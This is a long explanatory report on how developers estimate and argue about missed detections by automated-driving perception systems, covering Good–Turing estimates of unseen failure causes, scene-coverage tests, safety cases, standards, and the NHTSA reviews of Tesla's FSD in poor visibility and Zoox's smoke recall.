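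Tesla, the best-known developer to rely on cameras, began removing radar from its cars in 2021. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, has argued that people also drive by sight, and that when radar and camera readings conflict, the software has to choose between them. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues list the advantages of cameras as high resolution, low price and the ability to show texture, which helps to identify lane markings and pedestrians' intentions. They list the weaknesses as poor distance estimates and sensitivity to low sun and bad weather.

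Sensors often disagree. In the nuScenes comparison, only one of the two detectors found the object in 31 per cent of cases. But these were all real objects, so the detector that reported something was right each time. Removing the lidar would have ended the disagreement, but the system would have missed another 22 per cent of the objects. The detectors' miss rates were much closer at short range, where the camera missed 19 per cent of objects and the lidar 16 per cent. Neither detector was Tesla's, so the figures are weak evidence of how many objects its cars miss.

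A camera-only developer cannot divide a strict target between different kinds of sensor. Running several networks on the same images helps only a little if their errors are as correlated as in Gottschalk's experiments. The developer therefore needs direct evidence for the whole system and faces the approval trap again.

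## What supports a claim that few triggering events remain unknown?

Whichever sensors a developer chooses, testing will reveal some misses with causes that nobody predicted, and the developer has to judge how many such causes remain unknown. ISO 21448, as quoted in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024), requires developers to show "with sufficient confidence" that unknown hazardous scenarios add no more risk than the acceptance criteria allow. No test can show that nothing unknown remains, because a condition that arises once in a billion hours is very unlikely to occur during any affordable test. But under certain assumptions, testers can estimate how often a component will miss an object for a reason they have not yet found.

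### Few misses or few surprises

Suppose detector A misses 200 objects in 10,000 hours, all because of three conditions, and detector B misses 20 in the same time, each for a different reason. B's miss rate is a tenth of A's, but B's developers should expect the next miss to have a cause they haven't seen before. A's developers can work on the three conditions or stop the car from driving in them.

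A test long enough to show that the overall miss rate is low also shows that the miss rate from unknown causes is low, because the total includes those misses. If the test did produce misses and engineers have since dealt with the causes they found, developers need a separate estimate of how often the remaining, unseen causes will produce a miss. *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, a report from the automotive standards body ASAM, similarly describes the standard's aim as a sufficiently low likelihood of meeting further unknown and unsafe scenarios.

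### Counting the causes seen once

The standard tool for this is the Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing. Suppose a fleet drives 10,000 hours in conditions that represent its later use. Testers confirm 200 misses and sort them into 30 kinds by cause. Twelve kinds occurred once, five occurred twice, and the rest more often. The estimate uses only the kinds seen once:

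$$\text{share of further misses with a new cause} \approx \frac{f_1}{n} = \frac{12}{200} = 6\%$$

$$\text{rate of misses with a new cause} \approx \frac{f_1}{t} = \frac{12}{10{,}000} = 0.0012 \text{ per hour}$$

Here f₁ is the number of kinds seen once, n is the number of misses and t is the driving time. This works because the misses could have happened in a different order, with any of the 200 coming last. In 12 of those 200 cases, the last miss would have been the first of its kind.

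Testers can estimate the rate of misses from causes they have not yet seen by dividing the number of causes seen exactly once by the hours of testing, t. This works however common or rare the individual causes are. A cause that produces λ misses an hour stays unseen for t hours with probability e^(−λt), so the expected rate of misses from all unseen causes is the sum of λe^(−λt). The expected number of causes seen exactly once is the sum of λte^(−λt), which is t times as large.

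Twelve is a small number, so the estimate is rough. Its standard error is about

$$\frac{\sqrt{f_1 + 2f_2}}{t} = \frac{\sqrt{12 + 2 \times 5}}{10{,}000} \approx 0.0005$$

where f₂ is the number of kinds seen twice. The 95 per cent range runs from about 0.0003 to 0.0021 misses an hour. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) gives the exact expected error for a fixed number of observations. *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator* (2021) works out how large that error can get for a given sample size and number of kinds, which helps testers who don't want to guess how the causes are distributed.

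If every known cause had occurred at least twice, the Good–Turing estimate would be zero. That would be misleading, because a single unseen cause with a rate of 0.0003 an hour still has a 5 per cent chance of staying hidden for 10,000 hours. This is the rule of three again, so the estimate does not reduce the driving that a strict target requires. Its advantage is that testers can use it after a campaign in which the component missed objects.

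### From unseen misses to harm

To judge whether 0.0012 misses an hour is acceptable, developers have to relate that rate to harm. Putze and colleagues examined how ISO 21448 does this and found that its clauses on hazards, triggering conditions and test strategy do not require anyone to quantify risk, although its examples of acceptance criteria are mostly quantitative. Developers can therefore comply using either a number or expert judgement.

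Putze and colleagues also criticised the annex formula that divides an accepted rate of harm by the probabilities of exposure, failed control and severe injury. It handles one hazardous behaviour at a time, although several can lead to the same injury. It leaves out some dependences, such as how severity depends on the preceding behaviour. It also treats the probabilities as known from field data, although they depend on the system. In their example, ice falls from a lorry onto an automated car. How often the car is behind a lorry depends on its operational design domain and on whether its route planner prefers motorways.

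They propose adding up the risk over every combination of triggering condition T, hazardous behaviour B and hazardous event E:

$$P(\text{harm}) \le \sum_{T,B,E} P(T)\,P(B \mid T)\,P(E \mid B,T)\,P(\text{harm} \mid E,B,T)$$

The sum covers only known combinations, under the stated assumption that harm arises in no other way. Unknown triggering events need a separate term, and the Good–Turing estimate can be used as its first factor.

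The earlier example target allowed the car to fail to respond to a pedestrian once in 50,000 hours. If every miss with a new cause makes the car fail to respond, the fleet's unseen causes alone would lead to such a failure once in about 830 hours, 60 times too often. To get an upper limit of once in 50,000 hours, the fleet would have to drive at least 150,000 hours and finish with no cause seen only once. Even then, the target assumes that one miss in 2,000 leads to severe injury. Nobody can check that share for unseen causes, and a condition that arises mainly at crossings would be much more dangerous than average.

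### How many causes are left?

Ecologists use similar counts to estimate how many species they have not yet found. The estimator by Anne Chao gives a lower bound on the number of unseen kinds:

$$\frac{f_1^2}{2f_2} = \frac{12^2}{2 \times 5} \approx 14$$

The fleet would have at least 44 causes in total, including the 30 already found. If the 14 unseen causes share the estimated 0.0012 misses an hour equally, each produces one miss in about 12,000 hours. The total has no upper bound, because there could be a million more causes too rare to appear. The combined rate of misses from unseen causes is therefore more useful for a safety argument than the number of those causes.

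Testers often plot the number of known causes against driving time and stop when the curve flattens. The slope at the end of this saturation curve is the rate at which new causes appear, so a flat curve is good evidence about the next few thousand hours. Extending it much further depends on the formula. Suppose the fleet knew 20 causes after 5,000 hours and 30 after 10,000. Two common formulas for reliability growth fit both points exactly:

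$$N(t) = a\,(1 - e^{-bt}) \qquad\text{and}\qquad N(t) = c\,\ln(1 + dt)$$

| Hours driven | Causes found, formula with a ceiling | Causes found, logarithmic formula |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 20 | 20 |
| 10,000 | 30 | 30 |
| 20,000 | 38 | 42 |
| 100,000 | 40 | 73 |
| 1 million | 40 | 120 |

Under the first formula, only ten causes remain unknown, while under the second, further testing would keep finding new ones indefinitely. Doubling the test to 20,000 hours would reveal eight more causes under the first formula and twelve under the second, a difference that chance could easily produce.

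### Counting scenes instead of misses

Another approach is to check whether the test drives contained every type of traffic scene. Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, treat this as the coupon collector's problem, which concerns how many packets a collector must buy to own every football sticker. They sort recorded scenes into types such as "cut-in", count how often each occurs, and add an imaginary type with a chosen frequency. Repeated simulations then draw scenes at random until every type, including the imaginary one, has appeared. If the real recordings contain more scenes than were needed in 95 per cent of the simulations, Hauer and colleagues consider the list of types complete down to that frequency.

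They invented three of their four sets of frequencies and took the fourth from US data sorted by hand into six types. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to drone recordings of German motorways. A neural network sorted three-second scenes into categories by the positions and speeds of up to nine vehicles. The table shows how many scenes each study required for 95 per cent certainty.

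| Scene types | New type: 1 scene in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, US data (Hauer and colleagues) | 3,063 | 29,988 | 299,330 |
| 30, invented (Hauer and colleagues) | 46,007 | 47,876 | 299,600 |
| 64, motorway (Roßberg and colleagues) | 3,853 | 29,544 | 296,881 |
| 128, motorway (Roßberg and colleagues) | 29,986 | 35,549 | 301,999 |
| 253, motorway (Roßberg and colleagues) | 35,773 | 39,144 | 296,292 |

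When the imaginary type is the rarest, the number of scenes needed is close to what the rule of three gives, which is 3,000, 30,000 or 300,000. When some known types are rarer still, the number rises because the simulation also runs until those appear. Roßberg and colleagues conclude that finer categories require more data. They say this contradicts Hauer's finding that the number of types hardly matters, but the results are compatible because Hauer's set with 30 types shows the same effect.

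The motorway figures are rougher than they look. Roßberg and colleagues acknowledge that they ran far fewer simulations than their accuracy target required. They also selected about equal numbers of scenes that led to a left lane change, a right lane change and no lane change. The method depends on how often each category occurs, and these frequencies don't match real traffic, where drivers mostly stay in their lane. Roßberg and colleagues also know of no reliable way to choose the number of categories.

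A list that is complete in this sense can still omit many rare types. Even if every unknown type occurs in fewer than one scene in 10,000, a thousand types that each occur in one scene in 100,000 could together account for 1 per cent of all scenes. The Good–Turing method estimates the combined share of all unknown types.

Other researchers define the types by tags and look for combinations that don't appear in the data. de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, developed measures of how well scenes collected from driving data cover what they should. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) reports that 3,702 classes of scene never appeared in 113,767 segments of simulated driving. These were too many to examine one by one, so the paper instead examines pairs of features that never occurred together, such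 as a stop sign and heavy traffic. Tags are a practical way to find gaps in test data, but Roßberg and colleagues point out that they cannot reveal a scenario that no tag describes.

In software testing, counting types of behaviour supports a stronger conclusion. *STADS* (2018) treats each new behaviour of a program as a new species and applies the Good–Turing estimate to randomly generated inputs. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) argues that if the inputs have exposed no error, the estimate is an upper bound on the chance that the next one will, since an error would count as a new species. The same reasoning would apply to types of road scene only if the detector behaved the same way throughout each type. The cars that failed to brake for reflective strips did so in a familiar type of scene, a pedestrian on a crossing at night, which would not have counted as new in a list of types.

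### Do failure rates fall as engineers fix causes?

Reliability-growth models describe how failures become rarer as engineers find and correct faults. Both formulas for the saturation curve come from such models. The data for automated driving are mostly records of disengagements, in which the car leaves automated mode, because California requires companies that test there to report them along with their mileage.

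*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) applies eight such models to 528 disengagements that Waymo reported over 51 months. The models gave different predictions, and most were consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic about the next interval. Correcting for past bias brought most of the predictions closer together, and the best estimate of the median distance to the next disengagement was 7,000 to 8,000 miles. According to the paper, the models are useful for planning but unsuitable for showing that serious failures are very rare.

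*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) fitted a monthly trend to reports from four companies between December 2017 and November 2019. The ranges in the last column are calculated from its standard errors.

| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Monthly change in rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2.1% | −5.1% to +1.0% |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7.0% | −9.1% to −4.7% |
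| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −13.6% | −20.4% to −6.2% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.8% | −3.6% to +5.5% |

Cruise and Pony AI improved, while the data show no clear trend for Waymo or Zoox. Waymo's monthly figures varied about twice as much as they would if the events were independent. If Pan and colleagues had not allowed for this, they would have found weak evidence that Waymo improved. They note that changes in routes or the fleet could explain some of the variation, and that their monthly totals hide differences between vehicles. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021) models the same four companies' disengagements in more detail and, according to Pan and colleagues, also finds that some of the companies improved.

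Disengagements are a poor substitute for misses because, as Pan and colleagues warn, disengagement reports leave out hazardous behaviour that did not prompt anyone to take over. A falling miss rate also doesn't show that few causes remain unknown. If engineers removed all 30 causes seen in the fleet example, the miss rate would drop by 94 per cent, from 0.02 to 0.0012 an hour, but the rate of misses from unseen causes would not change.

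### What can make the estimate wrong

The Good–Turing estimate is biased unless it is based on driving that represents later use. Hauer and colleagues give the example of a team that keeps collecting data in the flatlands and never encounters mountain scenarios. Directed searches for failures are the best way to discover causes, but they also bias the estimate. Suppose a simulator search produces 100 further misses, including second examples of five causes seen once on the road. Adding these misses to the count lowers the estimate from 6 per cent to 7 ÷ 300, or 2.3 per cent, although neither the car nor the road has changed. A search for unusual scenes can just as easily inflate the figure. Testers should therefore keep a separate set of ordinary drives for the estimate. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* reviews ways to reduce field testing and finds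 none that could fully replace it, which supports keeping those drives.

Misses also come in clusters. If one snow shower causes five misses of the same new kind, the tester records a cause seen five times, although the fleet has met the condition only once. A safer value for f₁ is the number of causes that appeared on only one drive. If four of the causes recorded more than once had each appeared on only one drive, f₁ would rise from 12 to 16 and the estimate to 0.0016 an hour.

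**Testers have no agreed way to sort misses by cause.** The estimate depends on how they do it. It is zero if they put all 200 misses under "poor visibility", because no cause then appears only once, and 100 per cent if they treat every miss as unique. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) notes that a "case" can mean anything from a driving situation to a changed patch of pixels. In Zhu's workshops, described earlier, few specific conditions came up in more than one scene, while the broad groups recurred.

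*Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) shows the effect on data from body-worn motion sensors, extending the Good–Turing idea to situations seen fewer than a chosen number of times. Sorting about 1,500 short recordings by activity gave 14 situations. Adding the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement gave 78, and the share of the data in rarely seen situations rose. With an even finer division, about 95 per cent of the data belonged to situations seen fewer than five times. Pal and colleagues found the same figure for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis code and take this as a sign that the method is general. A simpler explanation is that both samples were small for so many categories. The paper also calculates these results from observed frequencies, which give a situation that never occurred a probability of zero.

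A workable rule is to count two misses as the same kind if one correction would remove both. The team should write the rule down before the test and have two people sort the misses independently. Each miss that nobody can explain should count as a separate cause seen once. Ten such misses would raise the fleet's estimate from 0.0012 to 0.0022 an hour.

An estimate of how many triggering events remain unknown applies only to the software version, places and period of the test. New kinds of vehicle or clothing can introduce new triggering events, and so can retraining the network.

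Testers cannot count a cause that hides objects from both the component and the reference, because they never notice the misses. If they notice half of all misses regardless of cause, they can correct the estimate by doubling it. No such correction works if they notice nearly all misses in clear weather but none in dense fog. The curve of known causes will then flatten even though the causes in fog remain hidden.

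### The heavy tail

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, raised the best-known objection to finding and fixing causes one by one. Suppose a thousand causes each produce one miss per million hours on average, or one every 1,000 hours in total. A test of 10,000 hours reveals about ten of them. If engineers correct all ten perfectly, 990 remain and the miss rate falls by 1 per cent. Finding half the causes would take nearly 700,000 hours of testing.

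*Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) compares two cars that each meet a dangerous surprise once every million miles. The first car can meet 100 different surprises and the second 100,000. Both drive a billion miles, and engineers then fix the surprises found. The two table rows on how many causes occurred follow from Koopman's figures.

| | 100 causes | 100,000 causes |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between surprises from one cause | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
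| Surprises during the test | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Causes that occurred | All 100 | About 995 |
| Causes that occurred exactly once | None | About 990 |
| Distance between surprises after the fixes | No known limit | 1.01 million miles |

The second car's rare causes are so numerous that their total matters, which statisticians call a heavy tail. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, a post from the same year, Koopman concludes that a cycle of driving, failing and fixing might never reach acceptable safety. In his slides, he put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" because he was describing a possibility he had not measured.

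Testers can measure it, at least roughly. Both cars have the same overall number of surprises, but they differ in the number of causes seen only once. For the second car, the Good–Turing estimate is 990 surprises in a billion miles, which is correct. The estimate therefore remains valid when the tail is heavy, but it will stay high however diligently engineers fix what they find. In the fleet example, the five causes seen twice suggest that at least some of the tail consists of causes frequent enough to find and fix, because a thousand causes, each producing one miss in a million hours, would almost never produce a repeat in 10,000 hours.

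In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026), Koopman adds that a surprise need not contain anything unusual. A person with a hand on a signpost may be waiting to cross, or may be a construction worker holding a portable stop sign. A detector can recognize people, poles and signs and still fail on the combination. He grants that nobody has to catch every such case, only enough for people to accept the remaining risk, but he thinks this is easily a decade away for robotaxis, if it is possible at all.

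### Three ways to deal with a heavy tail

Developers can limit the operational design domain. Suppose 400 of the thousand causes arise only in snow, in fog or after dark. A car that does not drive in those conditions avoids all 400, including the 396 or so that nobody has discovered. That is far more than the ten fixes address. But the car has to recognise the conditions in time, and the other 600 causes remain.

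A second reply is that fixes can generalise. Koopman's team once found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction zones. Better training data for yellow clothing could help with both raincoats and high-visibility jackets. If each of the ten fixes removed 50 of the thousand causes, the miss rate would fall by half instead of by 1 per cent.

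Developers need evidence that a fix has this effect. Koopman cites a March 2026 news report about a school district that tried and failed to help Waymo train its cars to stop for school buses. He suspects that networks trained to go directly from sensor data to driving decisions are hard to correct, but calls this speculation. More test drives could show whether new causes have become rarer, but only slowly. If the fixes had achieved nothing, another 10,000 hours of driving would reveal about ten new causes on average. There would still be a 7 per cent chance of finding five or fewer, so a team that found five could not be sure that it had halved the rate.

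The third reply is to design the vehicle so that a miss does little harm. Robotaxi companies already use remote assistants for situations the car cannot resolve. Koopman considers them essential outside tightly restricted conditions, and names four requirements. The car must detect when it needs help, the assistant must understand the scene, there must be enough time and control to act, and the assistants' own mistakes must be rare. The first requirement is a serious obstacle for false negatives. A car can request help when its estimate of a traffic light's colour is uncertain, but a pedestrian missing from the object list produces no uncertain estimate to trigger a request.

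A second sensor channel can help if it detects objects the first one misses. Its performance on causes seen only once is the best available guide to its performance on unseen causes, because those seen once are the rarest in the data. If the second channel found the object in 11 of the fleet's 12 cases of this kind, its observed success rate would be 92 per cent, but with so few cases, testers could claim with 95 per cent confidence only that the true rate is at least about 66 per cent. They would also have to find the 12 misses without using the second channel, because if it served as the reference, it would appear to have caught every miss.

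## How is the safety argument put together and checked after release?

To show that a car is safe enough to release, developers write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe under stated assumptions. The evidence includes the miss rate and an estimate of unseen causes of misses, which are not enough by themselves. Developers must keep checking the assumptions after release because traffic and software change.

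### The parts of a safety case

A safety case starts with a broad claim, such as "the car stops for pedestrians on crossings". This claim is divided into narrower ones until each can be supported with evidence, such as a test result. Assumptions are statements the argument relies on but does not support. A defeater is a specific doubt that would undermine a claim if justified, such as the suspicion that test mannequins are easier to detect than people.

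Salay and colleagues follow the computer scientist John Rushby's suggestion that the steps between claims should be deductive, meaning that if the narrower claims are true, the broader one must be true as well. Generalising from test results can always go wrong, but it happens only at the bottom of the argument, so reviewers know where to look for weak points.

### A case for the pedestrian detector

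In the night-time braking example, the top claim is that the detector's misses do not cause unreasonable risk. Under the invented figures used earlier, this means at most one severe injury per 100 million hours, so the car may fail to respond to a pedestrian at most 20 times per million hours. The case assumes that the brakes and the planner work as designed.

| Claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
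|---|---|---|
| 20 failures to respond per million hours are acceptable | Accident statistics, traffic recordings | Pedestrians are in the car's path more often than assumed |
| Only misses longer than about a second stop the car from braking in time | Braking calculation, test-track runs | A wet road leaves less time |
| Known conditions cause at most 12 such misses per million hours | Tests in each condition, weighted by exposure | Testers counted frames as separate trials |
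| **Weakest step:** unknown conditions cause at most 8 | Ordinary road driving, causes seen only once | The test drives differed from later use |
| The reference data contain the people whom the detector missed | Random checks with a different sensor | Fog hid the same people from both |
| The cars on the road match the car that was tested | Software records, monitoring | Developers retrained the network |

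Adding the limits of 12 and 8 to get 20 is a deductive step. The claim about unknown conditions is the weakest because testers cannot stage conditions nobody has thought of, so the evidence has to come from ordinary driving. Supporting a limit of 8 per million hours requires about 375,000 hours without a long miss from a new cause. A fleet of 100 cars, each driven ten hours a day, would take just over a year to accumulate those hours.

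The doubts about the individual claims also add up. If each of the six claims has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 30 per cent. A developer who wants 95 per cent confidence in the top claim therefore needs stronger evidence for each claim below it.

### Linking a detector's errors to crashes

Salay and colleagues found that published safety cases often did not connect the detector's performance to the vehicle's safety. One earlier template included the claims that the vehicle has at most 89 crashes per million miles and that its detector identifies traffic lights in 87 per cent of the images that contain them. It did not show how the detection rate affects the crash rate.

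Their own template, ISCaP, fills this gap with hazardous misperception patterns. Each pattern combines a driving situation with a sequence of perception errors that would cause a crash in it. In one example, the car is waiting to turn left while another car approaches. Several missed frames in a row could make the planner believe that the road is clear. An error pattern can be as specific as "a miss within 20 metres in at least 30 per cent of the frames". In simplified form, the bound on crashes is

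$$R_{\text{crash}} \le \sum_i R(\text{situation}_i)\; P(\text{errors}_i \mid \text{situation}_i)\; P(\text{crash} \mid \text{errors}_i, \text{situation}_i)$$

Suppose the left-turn situation arises once every two hours, the detector makes the dangerous sequence of errors once in 10 million such situations, and half of these cases end in a crash. This pattern contributes one crash in 40 million hours. Testers can measure the detector's error rate with recordings, but how often the situation arises and how often the errors lead to a crash depend mainly on traffic and on how the vehicle drives.

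The formula covers only the listed patterns, so ISCaP includes a separate claim that these patterns cover every hazardous error in each situation. Salay and colleagues think analysis and experiments can identify the dangerous sequences. That is plausible for a planner with known rules, but much harder for one that is a neural network.

ISCaP also assumes that all other parts of the vehicle work as designed, although developers can replace this assumption with, for example, a known failure rate for the camera. The argument for the whole vehicle and the evidence about the detector belong in other parts of the safety case.

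### A complete case for a simulated car

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for the machine-learning component of SMIRK, an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians and brakes for them in an industry-grade driving simulator. Anyone can inspect both the software and the safety argument, which is rare in this field.

Borg and colleagues followed AMLAS, a University of York method that covers machine learning from the safety requirements through data, training and testing to installation in the vehicle. AMLAS calls for 34 pieces of evidence and requires developers to test the trained network on data that had no influence on its training. Borg's team chose a minimal operational design domain, but the safety case was still large. A case for a car in ordinary city traffic would have to cover far more conditions.

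They also ran the whole braking system in the simulator, since many safety violations do not show up when testers examine the network alone. Their experience points to two decisions that affect misses:

- **Choosing between trained versions.** The team needed a single score to select a network, and that score determines how misses trade off against false alarms. If it counts both equally, it prefers a network with 10 misses and 20 false alarms to one with 5 misses and 30 false alarms, although the second overlooks half as many people. Borg and colleagues recommend that the whole team agree on the score.
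- **Relying on simulated data.** They found that the simulator particularly limited the value of negative examples, which show things other than pedestrians. A network could therefore produce more false alarms on a real street. If developers respond by raising the confidence threshold, the network will miss more people.

Borg and colleagues claim that their evidence is sufficient for SMIRK. The claim applies to simulated pedestrians in that narrow domain, and the case does not show how often the same network would miss people on a real road.

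### What standards and regulators ask for

ISO 21448 requires developers to show that the remaining risk meets the acceptance criteria for the whole vehicle, and to evaluate how the system responds to triggering conditions. But Patel and Jung point out that its example of a statistical argument assumes a single environment and does not state what holds in another. They conclude that meeting a target in clear weather counts as evidence for rain only after a test in rain. They also want developers to report how many independent sequences the test used and the share of correct detections the component kept.

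ISO/PAS 8800, which covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles, requires developers to identify when a component meets its safety requirements for only some of its possible inputs, and to report this to the team responsible for the surrounding system. For example, if a detector meets its target for missed objects by day but not in fog, the vehicle team could keep the car out of fog or add another sensor. A cautious developer would also report conditions in which there are too few data to tell whether the detector meets the target.

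The American standard UL 4600, for autonomous products, is more explicit about misses. Hoss and colleagues reviewed the version that went to a vote before publication. It requires a developer who claims that perception works acceptably to provide at least its false negative and false positive rates, but lets the developer decide how to measure them. A developer could therefore have used either of the two counting rules compared earlier to produce the required figure, although they gave very different results for the same scene.

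The UN regulation on automated lane keeping, as Hoss and colleagues described it in 2021, sets a minimum field of view and requires the system to detect conditions that shorten its range. An approved technical service tests whether the system perceives small targets, such as pedestrians and motorcycles, near the edges of this field. These tests can reveal a plainly inadequate sensor, but a few successful runs cannot show that misses are rare.

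In the United States, much of the evidence about misses reaches the government only after release. Manufacturers report crashes under a standing order, and the road safety agency NHTSA can demand internal documents. In July 2026, the agency was still working on competency standards for automated vehicles and aimed to finish them before the current presidential term ends, according to TTNews' *Zoox recalls robotaxis after navigation issues through smoke*.

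### Indicators tied to assumptions

UL 4600 introduced safety performance indicators for checking a safety case during operation. Each indicator is a measured value with a threshold, attached to a particular claim. If the value crosses the threshold, the claim no longer holds. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) distinguishes lagging indicators, such as the incident rate, from leading ones, such as perception monitor alarms, which can reveal a problem before anyone is hurt. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (2026) also describes assigning indicators to claims to check the underlying assumptions.

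For the pedestrian detector, the developers could agree on the following rules before release:

| Assumption | Indicator | Reopen the argument when |
|---|---|---|
| The pedestrian is in the car's path in 1 failure out of 100 | Share of nearby pedestrians who are in the path | The share is clearly above 1% |
| Fog makes up 0.5% of driving | Hours with visibility below 200 metres | The share is clearly above 0.5% |
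| The car fails to respond at most 20 times per million hours | Confirmed failures to respond | Four occur within 50,000 hours |
| Testers know the main causes of misses | Confirmed misses with a new cause | The first one occurs |
| The software is the tested version | Version number | Developers change the detector |

The first two indicators can be measured without any misses. If ordinary driving shows that 5 per cent of nearby pedestrians are in the path, the limit on failures to respond becomes five times stricter. The old test results are then no longer sufficient, even though the detector is as good as before.

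The threshold of four failures balances false alarms against delay. If the true rate is exactly at the limit, the chance of four or more failures in 50,000 hours is about 2 per cent. If the rate is five times the limit, the chance is 73 per cent. These figures hold only if the fleet records every failure. If it records only half, the chance of noticing the fivefold increase falls to 24 per cent.

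Most failures to respond cause no collision, so the cars need another way to record them. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a monitor that compares the objects reported by different perception models inside a zone around the vehicle. The zone's size depends on speed, steering angle and braking distance. If the models differ by more than the limit set in the hazard analysis, the monitor flags the disagreement, and engineers can use the logs for retraining.

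Restricting the comparison to this zone removes many harmless disagreements about distant objects. But it also excludes cases where one model misses a pedestrian at long range and detects them just before the zone begins, and engineers could use such late detections as a sign that the margin is shrinking.

### Tesla in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, drives the car using only cameras, while the driver remains responsible. In October 2024, NHTSA began investigating crashes in which the system had encountered poor visibility. In March 2026, it upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles. The document that opened the analysis, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, and six further incidents to examine.

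In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, Tesla's FSD software did not recognise common conditions that impaired the cameras, or it warned the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla's answers also revealed more crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

The alleged defect is that the warning came late or not at all, rather than that the system missed a vehicle. This makes sense for a supervised system, because the driver is supposed to compensate when the system misses something. In a safety case, that would be an assumption about controllability, and it fails if drivers do not know that the cameras' view of the road is impaired.

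Glare, fog and airborne dust were foreseeable conditions, and NHTSA describes them as relatively common. Tesla's engineers had anticipated the problem, since the company developed software to detect degraded camera vision when it began removing radar from its cars in 2021.

NHTSA learned of the crashes mainly from mandatory reports. In one, filed in June 2024, Tesla reported a fatal crash from November 2023. The next day, the company began developing an update to its visibility software. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes, which suggests that the other six would have happened anyway. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

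NHTSA also suspects that some crashes are missing from the count, because limits in Tesla's data and labelling prevented the company from identifying them uniformly. This weakens any argument based on fleet size. Tesla wrote, in a post that NHTSA has asked it to justify, that its cars together cover half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, and that FSD can therefore react safely to any scenario, however rare. At that pace, about 200 million miles a day, the fleet must encounter many rare conditions, but those miles support a claim about misses only if Tesla can find the misses in its data.

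In July 2026, the agency sent Tesla 24 requests. Many of them, in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), concern evidence that a safety case should already contain:

- the maximum distance at which the system detects and classifies objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare
- the poor-visibility conditions that the system cannot recognise
- the number of training and test examples with fog, glare or dust
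- the false negatives of the visibility software, which are failures to notice poor visibility, not missed objects
- whether changes that reduced unnecessary braking led to more false negatives

NHTSA also asked Tesla for everything related to its internal document "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. According to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026), an engineering analysis is the agency's last investigative step. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026), dated 6 August, gave Tesla until 23 September to complete eight of its answers, including those on this document, the individual crashes and the tests Tesla had carried out. At that point, NHTSA was still investigating whether the cars had a safety defect.

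### Zoox in heavy smoke

On 20 June 2026, an empty robotaxi operated by Zoox, an Amazon subsidiary, encountered heavy smoke that hid an active fire scene. Emergency crews had not closed off the scene with cones. The car drove into the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It then reversed with guidance from a remote operator. Zoox identified no injuries but recalled the software on all 105 of its cars. It filed the first version of NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) on 8 July and an updated version on 16 July.

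Zoox described the defect as software that "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke". This wording covers both perception and behaviour, and the company left the cause field blank in both versions. The hard braking suggests the car eventually detected something, but it may have detected the smoke too late, missed the fire scene behind it, or detected the danger in time and reacted too slowly. The object list and the planner's commands from those seconds would help distinguish these explanations.

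Smoke was foreseeable, and Zoox's engineers had already considered it, since the company wrote that its update "enhances existing capability" to detect and respond to smoke. Emergency scenes were also a known difficulty for driverless cars. Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) reports that, a week before the recall became public, the top US vehicle safety official described a "clear pattern" of such cars interfering with emergency crews.

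The incident on a public road revealed the weakness. Zoox notified NHTSA five days later, as required under a federal exemption programme it was part of, and searched for similar events but found none. This is limited reassurance, because a search can miss drives in which the software never registered the smoke.

Zoox released the new software on 15 July, 25 days after the incident. NHTSA's updated copy of the report does not describe how the company tested it. Ordinary driving could not have shown in that time that the update worked. If each of the 105 cars had driven ten hours a day since the affected software went into use on 23 April, there would have been one event in about 61,000 hours. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the new rate was lower would take about 183,000 hours without another event, or nearly six months at the same daily rate.

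Zoox could have obtained evidence much faster by replaying the recorded incident through the new software and by staging or simulating other smoke scenes. The replay would show whether the update handles that fire, and the other scenes would show whether it handles thinner smoke, different lighting or a fire around a corner. Zoox may have run such tests, but the public filings contain no results. Until the update was ready, the company strengthened its existing measures for keeping cars away from active fires. Doing so reduces the risk even if the detector is no better, provided Zoox learns of a fire before a car reaches it.
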